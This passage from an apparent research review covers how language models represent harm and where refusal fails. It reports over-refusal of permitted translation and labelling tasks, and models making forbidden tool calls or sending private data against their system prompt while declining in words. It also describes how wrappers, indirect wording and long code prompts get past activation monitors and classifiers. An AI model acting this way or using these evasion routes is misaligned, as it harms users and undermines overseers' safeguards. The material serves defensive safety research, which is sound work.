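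These figures can't be read as refusal rates, because a model can give a harmless response without refusing. It may tone the passage down, or the task may leave little room for the harmful text. The latter is likely in topic writing, where the model writes posts about an invented ethnic group. Averages also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only 1.3 harmful responses per hateful passage across the nine tasks, but human annotators judged its translations of all 94 hateful passages harmful.

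Chu and colleagues measured nothing inside the models, so their results can't show whether a model that translates a harmful passage has recognized it as harmful. In their most relevant test, they told six models to check whether a hateful passage was safe before translating it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful translations fell from 100% to 27.7%, and the other five models' rates fell below 5%. The researchers conclude that models can recognize harmful text but often don't use that ability, which would make many of these cases recognition failures.

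However, an instruction to check for safety also implies that the model should stop if the passage is unsafe. A model that already recognized the harm, but did not treat it as a reason to stop, would change its behaviour in the same way. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure how strongly the model represents harm at the passage's tokens during an ordinary translation.

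### Should the model refuse?

Chu and colleagues count every harmful output as a failure. They argue that a conscientious person who finds harmful material in a routine job would stop and report it, and they note that courts have convicted people for work that included translating extremist texts.

*DUAL-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, argues the opposite, that handling harmful content for a benign purpose should not automatically count as an attack. Lawyers often have to work with such content, and someone might want help understanding an image in which another person expresses thoughts of self-harm. Content moderators and researchers who study extremism have similar needs. A harm probe could give the pamphlet the same score whether a moderator or a recruiter wanted the translation.

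Developers' own rules can permit this kind of work. The Model Spec is OpenAI's formal framework for how its models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the version thezvi summarises in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, models may transform restricted content that a user supplies, such as hazardous information or sensitive personal data, but not sexual content involving minors. GPT-5.2's higher rate of harmful responses could therefore partly reflect deliberate policy rather than weaker safety training. But most of Chu and colleagues' passages concern violence, sex, self-harm or hate, which the rule on restricted content may not cover.

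Much of the disagreement is about what the output adds. The user already has the passage, and the harmful translations, summaries and polished versions stayed close to it, averaging above 4.9 on a five-point scale of reliance on the supplied text. So the model contributed little new knowledge. Even so, a translation can reach new readers, and polishing can make propaganda more persuasive. A one-word label for the text's sentiment does neither, so the case for refusing to give one is much weaker.

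### Refusals that depend on the task

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem) counts a refusal to translate or label a sensitive text as an error, even if the text is a harmful instruction. Chu and colleagues use the opposite standard, so the same refusal can lower a model's score in one study and raise it in the other.

Llama-3.1-8B's over-refusal rate depended strongly on the task. It was 36.7% for translation, 27.7% for sentiment labelling and 24.0% for keyword extraction, but only 0.5% for shuffling a text's words. Shuffling also exposes the model to alarming words, so the words alone can't explain the refusals. However, the number of texts varied by task, and the translation figure comes from only 49 prompts.

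Refusals of harmful requests were more uniform. Maskey and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction at layer 11 between harmful prompts that Llama refused and benign prompts that it answered. Ablating this direction reduced refusals from 68% to 20%, as mentioned earlier, and left refusals of ordinary benign prompts at 0%. They conclude that one direction controls these refusals across tasks.

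Over-refusals had a different geometry, which the researchers measured with the silhouette score. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when clusters are tight and far apart. At layer 12, prompts clustered by task with a score of 0.45. Within a task, the score for separating over-refused prompts from answered ones peaked at 0.17. A translation that Llama wrongly refused was therefore close to translations it carried out, rather than in a separate region for refusals.

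Part of this pattern is almost guaranteed because all the prompts for a task share a template. A probe could identify the task with 80% accuracy from the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so prompts would cluster by task whether or not the model refused.

A comparison of the directions themselves is more informative. Maskey and colleagues computed a separate direction for each task, then asked how much of the whole set a single direction could capture:

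| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

The contrast is large only in Llama. In the other two models, one direction summarises over-refusals almost as well as it summarises refusals of harmful requests.

The difference still matters for reducing over-refusal in Llama. Ablating the shared direction cut over-refusals from 55% to 25%, but also correct refusals from 65% to 20%. A method that steers differently for each task eliminated the over-refusals, but correct refusals still fell to 30%. The main analysis included only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment labelling.

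A model can also over-refuse when its harm signal is weak, which is the reverse of a conversion failure. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon found that harmless prompts with alarming words were refused 59% of the time, compared with 8% for other harmless prompts, even though the prompts with alarming words had an average harm-probe score of only 0.23. The same harm signal may therefore lead to different outcomes depending on the wording and the task.

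### Harmful requests that call for an action

When a model has tools, whether it has refused depends on its tool calls as well as its text. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), Cartagena and Teixeira describe models that decline in words while also making the forbidden tool call. A judge who read only the text would mark this response safe.

Rodríguez and colleagues examined how tools affect refusal step by step, using requests from AgentHarm. They gave eight models the same harmful requests in five conditions:

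1. **Conversation:** the model has no tools and has to answer in prose.
2. **Agent framing:** the system prompt describes an autonomous assistant that should act through tools, but there are no tools, and the model still has to answer in prose.
3. **Tools visible:** the model can see the tools for the harmful action but has to answer in prose. The system prompt mentions the tools without telling the model to use them.
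4. **Tools visible, with agent framing:** the system prompt also tells the model to act through tools, which conflicts with the instruction to answer in prose.
5. **Tool action:** the model has the same tools and system prompt, and the user's message tells it to carry out the request with them.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused:

| Model | Conversation | Agent framing | Tools visible | Tools visible, with agent framing | Tool action |
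|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

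Refusal fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points from conversation to tool action. Agent framing had little effect by itself. Making the tools visible lowered refusal in every model, even though the model still had to answer in prose. This step accounted for more than half of the total drop in seven of the eight models with agent framing, but in only two without it. Visible tools therefore weaken refusal on their own, but weaken it more when the prompt encourages their use.

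A model's refusal rate in conversation is a poor predictor of how often it will refuse when using tools. Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B both refused nearly all requests in conversation, but in the tool-action condition Qwen3-32B refused 29.5% and GPT-OSS-20B refused 79.4%.

The researchers scored the two settings differently. A language model judged the conversational replies, while a tool-using model counted as complying if it called any function the harmful task needs. Some models might make that call and refuse later. When Rodríguez and colleagues let the tasks run over several turns, Llama-3.1-8B ended 31.6% of them with a refusal, compared with 7.5% in a single turn. The other models' rates changed by about seven percentage points or less, so the extreme figure for Llama-3.1-8B is less reliable than the general pattern.

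### Readable harm and partly different neurons

Rodríguez and colleagues computed one harm direction from conversational prompts and another from tool-action prompts, both at the last token before the reply. The conversational direction also separated harmful from benign tool prompts, with an AUC of 0.758 to 0.913 depending on the model, and the tool direction separated harmful from benign conversational prompts, with an AUC of 0.732 to 0.941. A model that makes a harmful call therefore still has the information that distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones.

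But the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to 0.71, while two estimates from different requests in the same setting had a similarity of at least 0.94.

Part of the reason may be that different neurons produce the signal in the two settings. For every neuron in four late MLP layers, the researchers measured how much more it pushed along a shared harm direction on harmful requests than on benign ones. They identified the neurons that contributed more in conversation and those that contributed more with tools, then disabled each group by setting it to its average value on benign requests. In the seven models that aren't mixtures of experts, the harm reading in each setting fell more when they disabled that setting's neurons than the other setting's. Disabling that setting's neurons also had a larger effect than disabling random neurons with similar overall contributions. This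 held for groups of 800 neurons or more. The same test on attention heads gave inconsistent results, as did the neuron test in GPT-OSS-20B, which is a mixture of experts.

This is causal evidence about what produces the harm reading, but not about what produces refusal, because the researchers measured only how the reading changed, not whether the model then made the call.

### A higher threshold for refusal

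The models refuse less with tools, although harm is still readable. Rodríguez and colleagues, who plotted the probability of refusal against the harm reading, describe this as a higher threshold for refusal. In conversation, the models refused most harmful requests whatever the reading. With tools, they seldom refused below a certain reading and usually refused above it. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest readings, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points higher in conversation than with tools, depending on the model.

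An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a model refuses in conversation when the harm reading is above 2, and with tools only when it is above 6. Suppose also that adding tools lowers every reading by 1:

| Request | Reading in conversation | Outcome | Reading with tools | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but sensitive | 2.5 | Refuses | 1.5 | Complies |
| Mildly harmful | 4 | Refuses | 3 | Complies |
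| Very harmful | 9 | Refuses | 8 | Refuses |

The higher threshold explains why the model complies with the mildly harmful request. The lower reading alone would not have led it to comply, because 3 is still above the conversational threshold of 2.

The example also suggests why tool refusals might be more fragile. The very harmful request is 7 above the threshold in conversation but only 2 above it with tools, so an intervention that lowers the reading by 3 would stop only the tool refusal. Rodríguez and colleagues gradually ablated refusal directions and found that, among requests a model refused in both settings, the tool refusal usually failed first. Adversarial changes to the input text also overcame tool refusals more easily.

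The first row of the example also has a real counterpart. In conversation, the eight models refused between 23% and 61% of AgentHarm's benign requests, not counting replies that only mentioned missing tools. Some of these refusals may still have been about missing tools, because the requests asked for actions the models could not perform. But a threshold low enough to catch nearly every harmful request may also catch many harmless ones, so the conversational setting isn't a perfect standard for the tool setting.

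A threshold describes the model's behaviour without identifying the mechanism behind it. Suppose the real threshold is always 2, but visible tools create a push of 4 toward making a call, which is subtracted from the harm reading. With tools, the model then refuses only if the reading is above 6, just as it would if there were no push and the threshold were 6. Deng and colleagues' results on competing safety and continuation heads make this kind of push plausible.

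The harm reading may also partly measure refusal. Rodríguez and colleagues took it at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues had found that activations track refusal more than harm. Where the researchers could compute both a harm direction and a refusal direction, the two were closely aligned. If the reading already reflects part of the decision to refuse, it will predict refusal well even if that decision depends on something other than harm.

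The harm signal reading fell when the models had tools. In the seven models that aren't mixtures of experts, it was lower for 81% to 100% of requests. Readings along random directions shifted by similar amounts, so Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that tools don't specifically suppress the harm signal. A general drop could still affect refusal if later layers use that signal, but it can't be the whole explanation, because refusal also differed between requests with the same reading.

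### Restoring the signal

If tools raise the threshold, returning the signal to its conversational level should often fail to restore refusal. In the example, this would raise the mildly harmful request's signal from 3 to 4, which is still below the threshold of 6.

Gupta and colleagues' patching results broadly fit this prediction. Their five models made unsafe tool calls on 10% to 52% of the harmful requests that they had refused in chat. Activation along the refusal direction was lower with tools in every model except Llama-3.1-70B. Restoring it did not prevent most of the unsafe calls in any model except Gemma-3-27B, which had made few before patching. When the patched models still called a tool, 80% to 96% of the calls were unsafe, so the direction seems to influence whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

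But this is weak support for a threshold, because a patch would also fail if the direction did not control refusal. In Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B, ablating the direction made the models refuse more in chat. Command-R-7B is a better test because ablation cut its refusals in chat from 68% to 33%, and its direction was the only one to pass Arditi and colleagues' check for side effects on harmless prompts. Restoring the signal in Command-R-7B prevented 34% of unsafe calls. Gupta and colleagues also changed the wording of the requests when they added tools, so the tools may not account for the whole difference.

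### Private information in an ordinary message

Rodríguez and colleagues also tested a case where the action is ordinary and the harm is in the content, as it is with translation. In 250 scenarios, a user asked the model to send someone a third party's private information, which the system prompt prohibited. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of the requests in conversation and 0.4% when told to use the tool. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell from 86.4% to zero. The drop was much smaller in both Gemma models, and GPT-OSS-20B showed no clear change.

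The models' activations separated the private messages from benign ones almost perfectly, with AUC scores of 0.965 or higher. But the benign requests stated that the message contained no private information, so a probe could succeed just by detecting that statement.

### Applying the four premises

The four-premise test can't yet be applied to harmless tasks, because Chu and colleagues did not measure whether harm was readable, whether the reading tracked harm or wording, or whether changing it affected refusal. The last premise, that the model fails to refuse, also assumes it should have refused. If translating the pamphlet for a moderator is the right response, a model that represents the harm and still translates the pamphlet is working as intended.

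For tool calls, there is good evidence that harm is readable in the nested prompt. Rodríguez and colleagues compared harmful and benign requests in the same tool setting, a control that the experiments on lists lacked. It is less certain that the reading tracks harm itself, because they didn't separate the effect of harm from that of alarming words, and the reading overlaps with refusal.

Nobody has shown that changing the harm signal changes refusal when a model has tools. The neuron experiments measured only the harm reading, and the experiments that changed behaviour used refusal directions or altered the input. A better test would strengthen the harm signal over the request span, with the tools visible, and check whether the model stops making harmful tool calls but still makes benign ones.

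The failure to refuse is well established. In the multi-turn tests, seven of the eight models averaged between 69% and 89% of the criteria for completing a harmful task once they had called a harmful tool. A conversion failure is the best explanation for these cases, but it remains unproven without that test.

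## Monitors that read harm from activations

If a model represents harm but does not refuse, a monitor could read that harm from the activations and block the request. This requires the harm to be readable on prompts that the model answers. The monitor also has to catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, without blocking too many harmless ones. Tests only partly support each condition. Activation monitors are still useful in production, where companies train them on large amounts of data and combine them with other classifiers.

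### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues proposed the most direct version of this idea, Latent Guard, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. It takes the harm score from their clustering experiment, measured at the last token of the request, and averages it over all layers. It flags the prompt if the average is zero or higher.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. They tested both on jailbreaks that had already succeeded. On persuasion prompts, which surround a harmful request with reasons to answer it, Latent Guard caught 75% using Qwen2's activations, and Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. Across all the jailbreak methods, they describe Latent Guard as comparable to Llama Guard 3 or better.

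The model had answered these prompts, so they are the right kind of test for a monitor meant to catch the model's failures. But a test on harmful prompts alone doesn't show how often the monitor would block harmless prompts written in the same style.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, ran a stricter test on 15 models. They used 1,712 harmful prompts that had been reworded, framed persuasively or put in jailbreak wrappers. The 536 harmless prompts had similar wrappers or a violent-sounding word. For each model, they set every detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each detector then caught, as a median over the models:

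| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 23% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 24% |
| Linear probe at the last request token | 32% |
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Text-embedding classifier | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard's score, read at the last prompt token | 44% |

Llama Guard 3 beat Latent Guard in every model, including on persuasion prompts. At its original threshold, Latent Guard was close to guessing on requests in jailbreak wrappers. The share of harmful requests it missed and the share of harmless ones it flagged added up to between 78% and 96%, compared with 50% for Llama Guard 3 and 100% for guessing. Latent Guard's 75% on persuasion prompts may therefore partly reflect a threshold that flags many prompts of any kind.

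### Reading harm or reading the refusal

The best result in the table came from moving Latent Guard's score to the last prompt token. Activations there mostly track refusal, so the score might reflect the model's decision about whether to refuse.

Mishra and colleagues tested this on prompts that one model refused and another answered. Suppose both models' scores depend only on the text. If the score ranks the prompts that model A refused above those that model B refused 70% of the time, it must rank them the other way round 30% of the time. The two figures add up to 100%. If each model's score follows its own refusals, the sum is higher. The test statistic is the excess:

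Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

Here π(A) is how often A's score ranks a prompt that A refused above one that A answered, and π(B) is the same measure for B. If both were 70%, Π would be 0.4.

On a separate set of 1,048 prompts, Latent Guard's Π was 0.04 at the last request token and 0.23 at the last prompt token. The model's probability of opening with a refusal word, which reflects its decision by construction, had a Π of 0.45. So the earlier reading is nearly independent of the model's decision, and the later one partly reflects it. The researchers also tested 38 ways of reading the activations on the reworded prompts. Every method that clearly caught more than the model's own refusals did also followed that model's decision.

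A monitor that copies the model's decision to refuse can outperform the decision itself because it gives a graded score, which is still high when the model comes close to refusing but answers. Some of the improvement is also an artefact of how the researchers counted refusals, by searching for stock phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that had been counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that were worded differently.

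The independent reading at the last request token added little to what the text already showed. A classifier that used only a text embedding, a list of numbers summarising the prompt's meaning, did about as well as a probe trained on the same examples. The probe's one clear advantage was that, with 2,000 examples each of harmful and harmless prompts, it ranked persuasion prompts better than the classifier in all 15 models.

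These experiments read activations at only two token positions, so they could have missed harm information spread across the request's tokens. This gap is serious for nested requests, because the end of the user's message may be part of the wrapper.

### Softer wording

A monitor also has little to detect if a request's wording weakens the model's harm signal. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote each of 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same intent. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight attempts.

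Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary chat prompts. On the indirect versions, every monitor caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered:

| Monitor | Caught, if Gemma refused | Caught, if Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
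| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

The first four monitors read only the text, and the last three read Gemma's activations. Latent Guard did much better than Llama Guard 3 here, but it caught 28% of the direct versions that Gemma answered, while Llama Guard 3 caught 35%. Which works better evidently depends on the prompts.

Gemma's harm signal explains the pattern for Latent Guard. The average harm reading was 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations above that of ordinary prompts for requests that Gemma answered, and 3.1 to 4.9 above for those it refused. Latent Guard's threshold was 2.1, so most of the answered requests fell below it. This looks like a partial recognition failure, and a monitor that reads the same signal will share it.

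Karne tested pairs of monitors that flagged a prompt whenever either monitor did, but with the combined false-alarm rate held at 1%, no pair did better than the best single monitor. Fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on requests written at all three levels of directness, and on harmless examples, helped more. It then caught 89% of the held-out requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%. At least for this text classifier, much of the weakness came from its training data.

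### Unfamiliar phrasing and legitimate work

Probes also have trouble with harmful requests from sources they were not trained on. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon's probe gave AdvBench requests, the kind it was trained on, an average harm score of 0.97. Unsafe prompts from XSTest, which are worded differently, averaged only 0.49. The probe still detected more than alarming vocabulary, because XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts averaged 0.21.

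Adding harmful prompts from other sources to the training data made the probe more sensitive, but also raised its false-positive rate on XSTest's harmless prompts from 12% to 64%.

Legitimate work on a dangerous topic is even harder to classify. A security analyst and a criminal might both ask about the same malware, one to investigate an attack and the other to carry one out. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether probes can tell such requests apart, using 70 pairs that each contained a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic and in a similar form. The probes came from five models and were trained on AdvBench requests and ordinary instructions.

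The probes had an AUC of 0.996 to 0.999 on the broad comparison of harmful and harmless requests, but 0.701 to 0.860 on the matched pairs. Within a pair, the harmful request still scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. But at the thresholds set on the original data, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests and also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

A probe can score the harmful request above the legitimate one in every pair and still have no single threshold that separates harmful requests from legitimate ones. Suppose the harmful and legitimate requests score 9 and 7 on one topic, and 6 and 4 on another. A threshold of 5 catches both harmful requests but blocks the legitimate request that scored 7. A threshold of 8 blocks no legitimate requests but misses the harmful one that scored 6. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using matched pairs, the average of the two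 error rates was 23% to 33%.

Other kinds of probe trained on the same broad data made the opposite error. They blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

However, the activations did contain the information needed to separate the pairs. In the three models where Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs, the average error on held-out pairs fell to between 4% and 11%. Text-only classifiers also did fairly well after the same training, with errors of 12% to 20%. Broad training therefore seems to teach a probe to recognize dangerous topics, and the probe needs closely matched examples to learn which requests are harmful. No probe can verify from the prompt alone that a user is authorized to do the work.

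### How harmless text hides harmful text

A monitor that reads every token doesn't have to locate a nested request first, but it must then combine the token scores into one, a step called pooling. The simplest method is to take the mean, but this dilutes the scores from a short harmful request in a long harmless prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares several alternatives for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks.

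An attention-weighted mean gives some tokens more influence than others:

score = Σ exp(aⱼ) sⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the harm score of token j, and aⱼ determines its weight. The probe learns to compute both from the activations. If aⱼ is high for harmful tokens, they dominate the result. Setting aⱼ equal to sⱼ is a simple example of harm-weighted pooling.

Suppose a prompt has five consecutive harmful tokens that score 4 and 95 harmless tokens that score 0. The plain mean is 20/100 = 0.2. With harm weighting, each harmful token has a weight of exp(4) ≈ 54.6 and each harmless token has a weight of 1:

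score = (5 × 54.6 × 4) / (5 × 54.6 + 95 × 1) = 1,092 / 368 ≈ 2.97

If the threshold is 2, the weighted score catches the request and the plain mean misses it. But enough harmless tokens still dilute the weighted score. With 9,995 of them, the denominator becomes 10,268 and the score falls to 0.11.

The maximum token score would be 4 at any length, but a single mis-scored token can then trigger a false alarm, which is more likely in longer prompts. A compromise is to compute the weighted mean within every window of ten tokens and keep the highest result. In the example, the best window contains the five harmful tokens and five harmless ones, so its score is 1,092/278 ≈ 3.93, however long the prompt is.

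Kramár and colleagues found the same pattern when they put harmful requests into very long prompts made mostly of computer code. They had trained all of these probes only on short prompts:

| Pooling method | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Best window, attention-weighted | 3.0% | 1.2% |

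Training the attention-weighted probe on long prompts reduced its misses to 1.3%, with 1.2% false alarms, but took 22 times as much compute. Window pooling therefore provides most of the benefit with far less training. However, it can't detect harm that the model never represented, so it would help less with code wrappers if they weaken the model's representation of harm.

### Following harm through the layers

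Most of these monitors read one layer or average over several. HERALD, introduced by Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, instead tracks how the harm reading changes from layer to layer. It computes a separate harm direction for each layer and measures the last token's activation along it. The researchers found that this reading typically rises steadily for harmful prompts and stays flat or fluctuates for harmless ones.

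HERALD summarises each sequence with seven numbers: the final reading, the average, the total rise, the curvature, the share of steps that go up, the layer where the reading first passes a set level, and the reading at that layer. A small neural network then classifies the prompt from these numbers. For example, the readings 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0, 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 have the same final value and average. But the first sequence rises at every step and the second at only two of three, so HERALD can treat them differently.

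With each of four models, HERALD's average F1 score over eight test sets was 2.8 to 4.6 points higher than that of the better of two simpler activation methods. (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.) HERALD did less well against separate guard models. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful and harmless prompts in jailbreak wrappers, it scored 98.4 with OLMo2-7B, above the best guard's 96.9. With the other three models it scored 92.1 to 95.8, below two of the guards, although Mohammad and Bayazıt, who report these figures, write that it beat all the guards with every model.

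The steady rise that HERALD tracks may partly reflect a developing decision to refuse, rather than a growing judgement of harm. Mishra and colleagues found that Latent Guard's score at the last token of the prompt began to follow each model's own decision about halfway through the layers. If HERALD's signal also partly reflects refusal, that part would be weakest on requests that a model is fully willing to answer.

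### From a reading to an action

When a monitor detects harm, the simplest response is to return a fixed refusal. Another option is to steer the model so that it writes the refusal itself. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Bosco and Srinivasan compared the two in several kinds of language model. In Falcon-Mamba, steering triggered by a harm detector cut the success rate of one type of jailbreak from 98% to 5%, but a fixed refusal triggered by the same detector worked just as well.

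Their detector's training data included harmful and harmless requests in the same jailbreak wrappers, so the detector could not tell them apart by recognizing the wrapper alone.

### Probes in production

Probes are attractive in production because they add little computation. The model has already computed the activations, so only the probe itself has to be run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion.

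Their system, built at Anthropic, protects against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe checks the whole exchange as the model writes its reply. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

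The probe's loss function gives more weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe can treat the harmless beginning of an exchange as harmless even if the exchange later becomes harmful. Harm-weighted pooling serves a similar purpose, but it weights the scores instead of the training errors.

Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which tests a system without letting it affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The table compares it with three designs that did not use probes. Cost is relative to the oldest design, and a serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to most of the test questions:

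| System | Cost | Production queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The new system used about one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. It refused 0.05% of queries, though this is not strictly a false-positive rate because some of the refused queries may have been harmful. Cunningham and colleagues contrast that rate with a figure from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), where the original system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. But their own version of that older design refused only 0.073%, so the probe probably explains little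 of the improvement. Its main contribution was to reduce compute. The new system also had the fewest serious vulnerabilities, though testers found only one.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes to detect cyberattack requests in user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues report tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but no refusal rates from that deployment. The window probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of legitimate security requests, and missed 8.6% of short harmful ones. When they prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the same requests, it flagged 0.3% of the coding requests and 14.1% of the security requests, and also missed 8.6% of the harmful ones. Prompting the model cost more than 10,000 times as much as the probe.

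They also tested having the probe handle clear cases and pass uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty was large.

The production results are better than the tests of Latent Guard would suggest, partly because the companies trained their probes on much more data and for specific kinds of misuse. Anthropic's probe also reads the reply, where harm can become detectable even if the prompt gave only a weak signal. In Anthropic's tests, the errors of the probe and the separate classifier were more independent of each other than those of two classifiers, which helps explain why combining them worked better than in Karne's study.

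A trained probe can combine information about the topic, the wording and the reply into a judgement that the model never made, so none of this shows that the probes read a judgement the model made and then ignored. Such monitors can also be evaded.

### Refusals from outside the model

Safety classifiers complicate the study of refusal because a user may receive a refusal that the model did not write. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) separates classifier blocks from the model's own refusals using the stop reasons and error codes that providers return. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, an outside classifier blocked Claude Opus 5 on 17.4% of prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for nearly three-quarters of the model's apparent over-refusal.

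On a larger collection of 7,664 harmless, controversial and harmful prompts, classifiers blocked Opus 5 on 794 and the model wrote 790 refusals. The other five models had far fewer blocks, from none for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini to 146 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Jordan did not examine how the classifiers work, including whether they use activation probes.

False alarm rates depend heavily on the prompts. The 17.4% was measured on OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of harmless requests that look harmful, while Anthropic's earlier system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The classifiers protecting Opus 5 may also differ from that earlier system.

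With commercial models, a wrapper could lower the measured refusal rate by getting past an outside classifier, without changing how the model decides. Researchers who want to know why a commercial model stopped refusing therefore need to record which part of the system produced each refusal. Experiments on open models that researchers run themselves avoid this problem, unless the researchers add a classifier.

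## Steering and training that tie harm recognition to refusal

A monitor blocks harmful exchanges without changing the model. Other defences change the model by adding a vector while it runs, scaling its existing weights or retraining it. HARC, a training method from Chua and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to repair conversion failures. It made Llama-3.1-8B much safer against most of the jailbreaks they tested, but had little effect on requests wrapped in code.

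### Conditional steering

Adding a refusal vector to every prompt makes a model refuse harmless requests too, as some of the role-play edits did. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method called CAST that adds the vector only to certain prompts:

h′ = h + f · α · v

Here h is the activation, v is the refusal vector and α is its strength. The switch f is 1 or 0, depending on whether the activation's cosine similarity to a second vector, the condition vector, passes a threshold. The researchers computed a condition vector for harm from 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two sets.

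On new prompts, CAST raised refusals of harmful requests from 45.8% to 90.7% in a Qwen1.5 chat model and from 19.3% to 83.3% in Hermes 2 Pro. Refusals of harmless requests stayed below 2.5% in both. But the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, so the test does little to show whether the switch detects harm or only dangerous topics.

A wrapper could turn the switch off without removing the harm signal, because cosine similarity also falls when other parts of the activation grow, as in the multiple-choice example.

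CAST can also miss harm that becomes detectable only in the reply. Lee and colleagues describe a condition that generated text can trigger, but their implementation checks it only while the model processes the prompt, according to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on selective refusal that uses CAST for comparison.

### Scaling the weights of detection and refusal components

To strengthen the detection and refusal heads described earlier, the method in *From Detection to Refusal* doubles the output weights of the top 3% of attention heads of each kind. In some models, it also multiplies the output weights of 1% of the MLP neurons by 1.5. The edit is permanent and needs no training.

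Strengthening the detection heads should help only if they influence the refusal heads. The researchers tested whether they do, using pairs of prompts that differed in a single word, harmful in one and harmless in the other. In five of six models, patching the detection heads' outputs from the harmless prompt into the harmful one removed 20% to 35% of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution. In Llama-3-8B, it removed less than 1%, so that model may rely on another route.

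The researchers tested the edited models by generating new adversarial suffixes against them. These suffixes are strings of text that software optimises to prevent refusal when added to a request. The models gave safe replies about 70% of the time on average, compared with 43% before the edit.

The results for other jailbreaks varied. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of safe replies rose from 4% to 93% against fluent jailbreak prompts, but only from 4% to 20% when another model repeatedly rewrote the request. Chua and colleagues found a weak harm signal in prompts made with the same rewriting method, so the detection heads may have had less to amplify.

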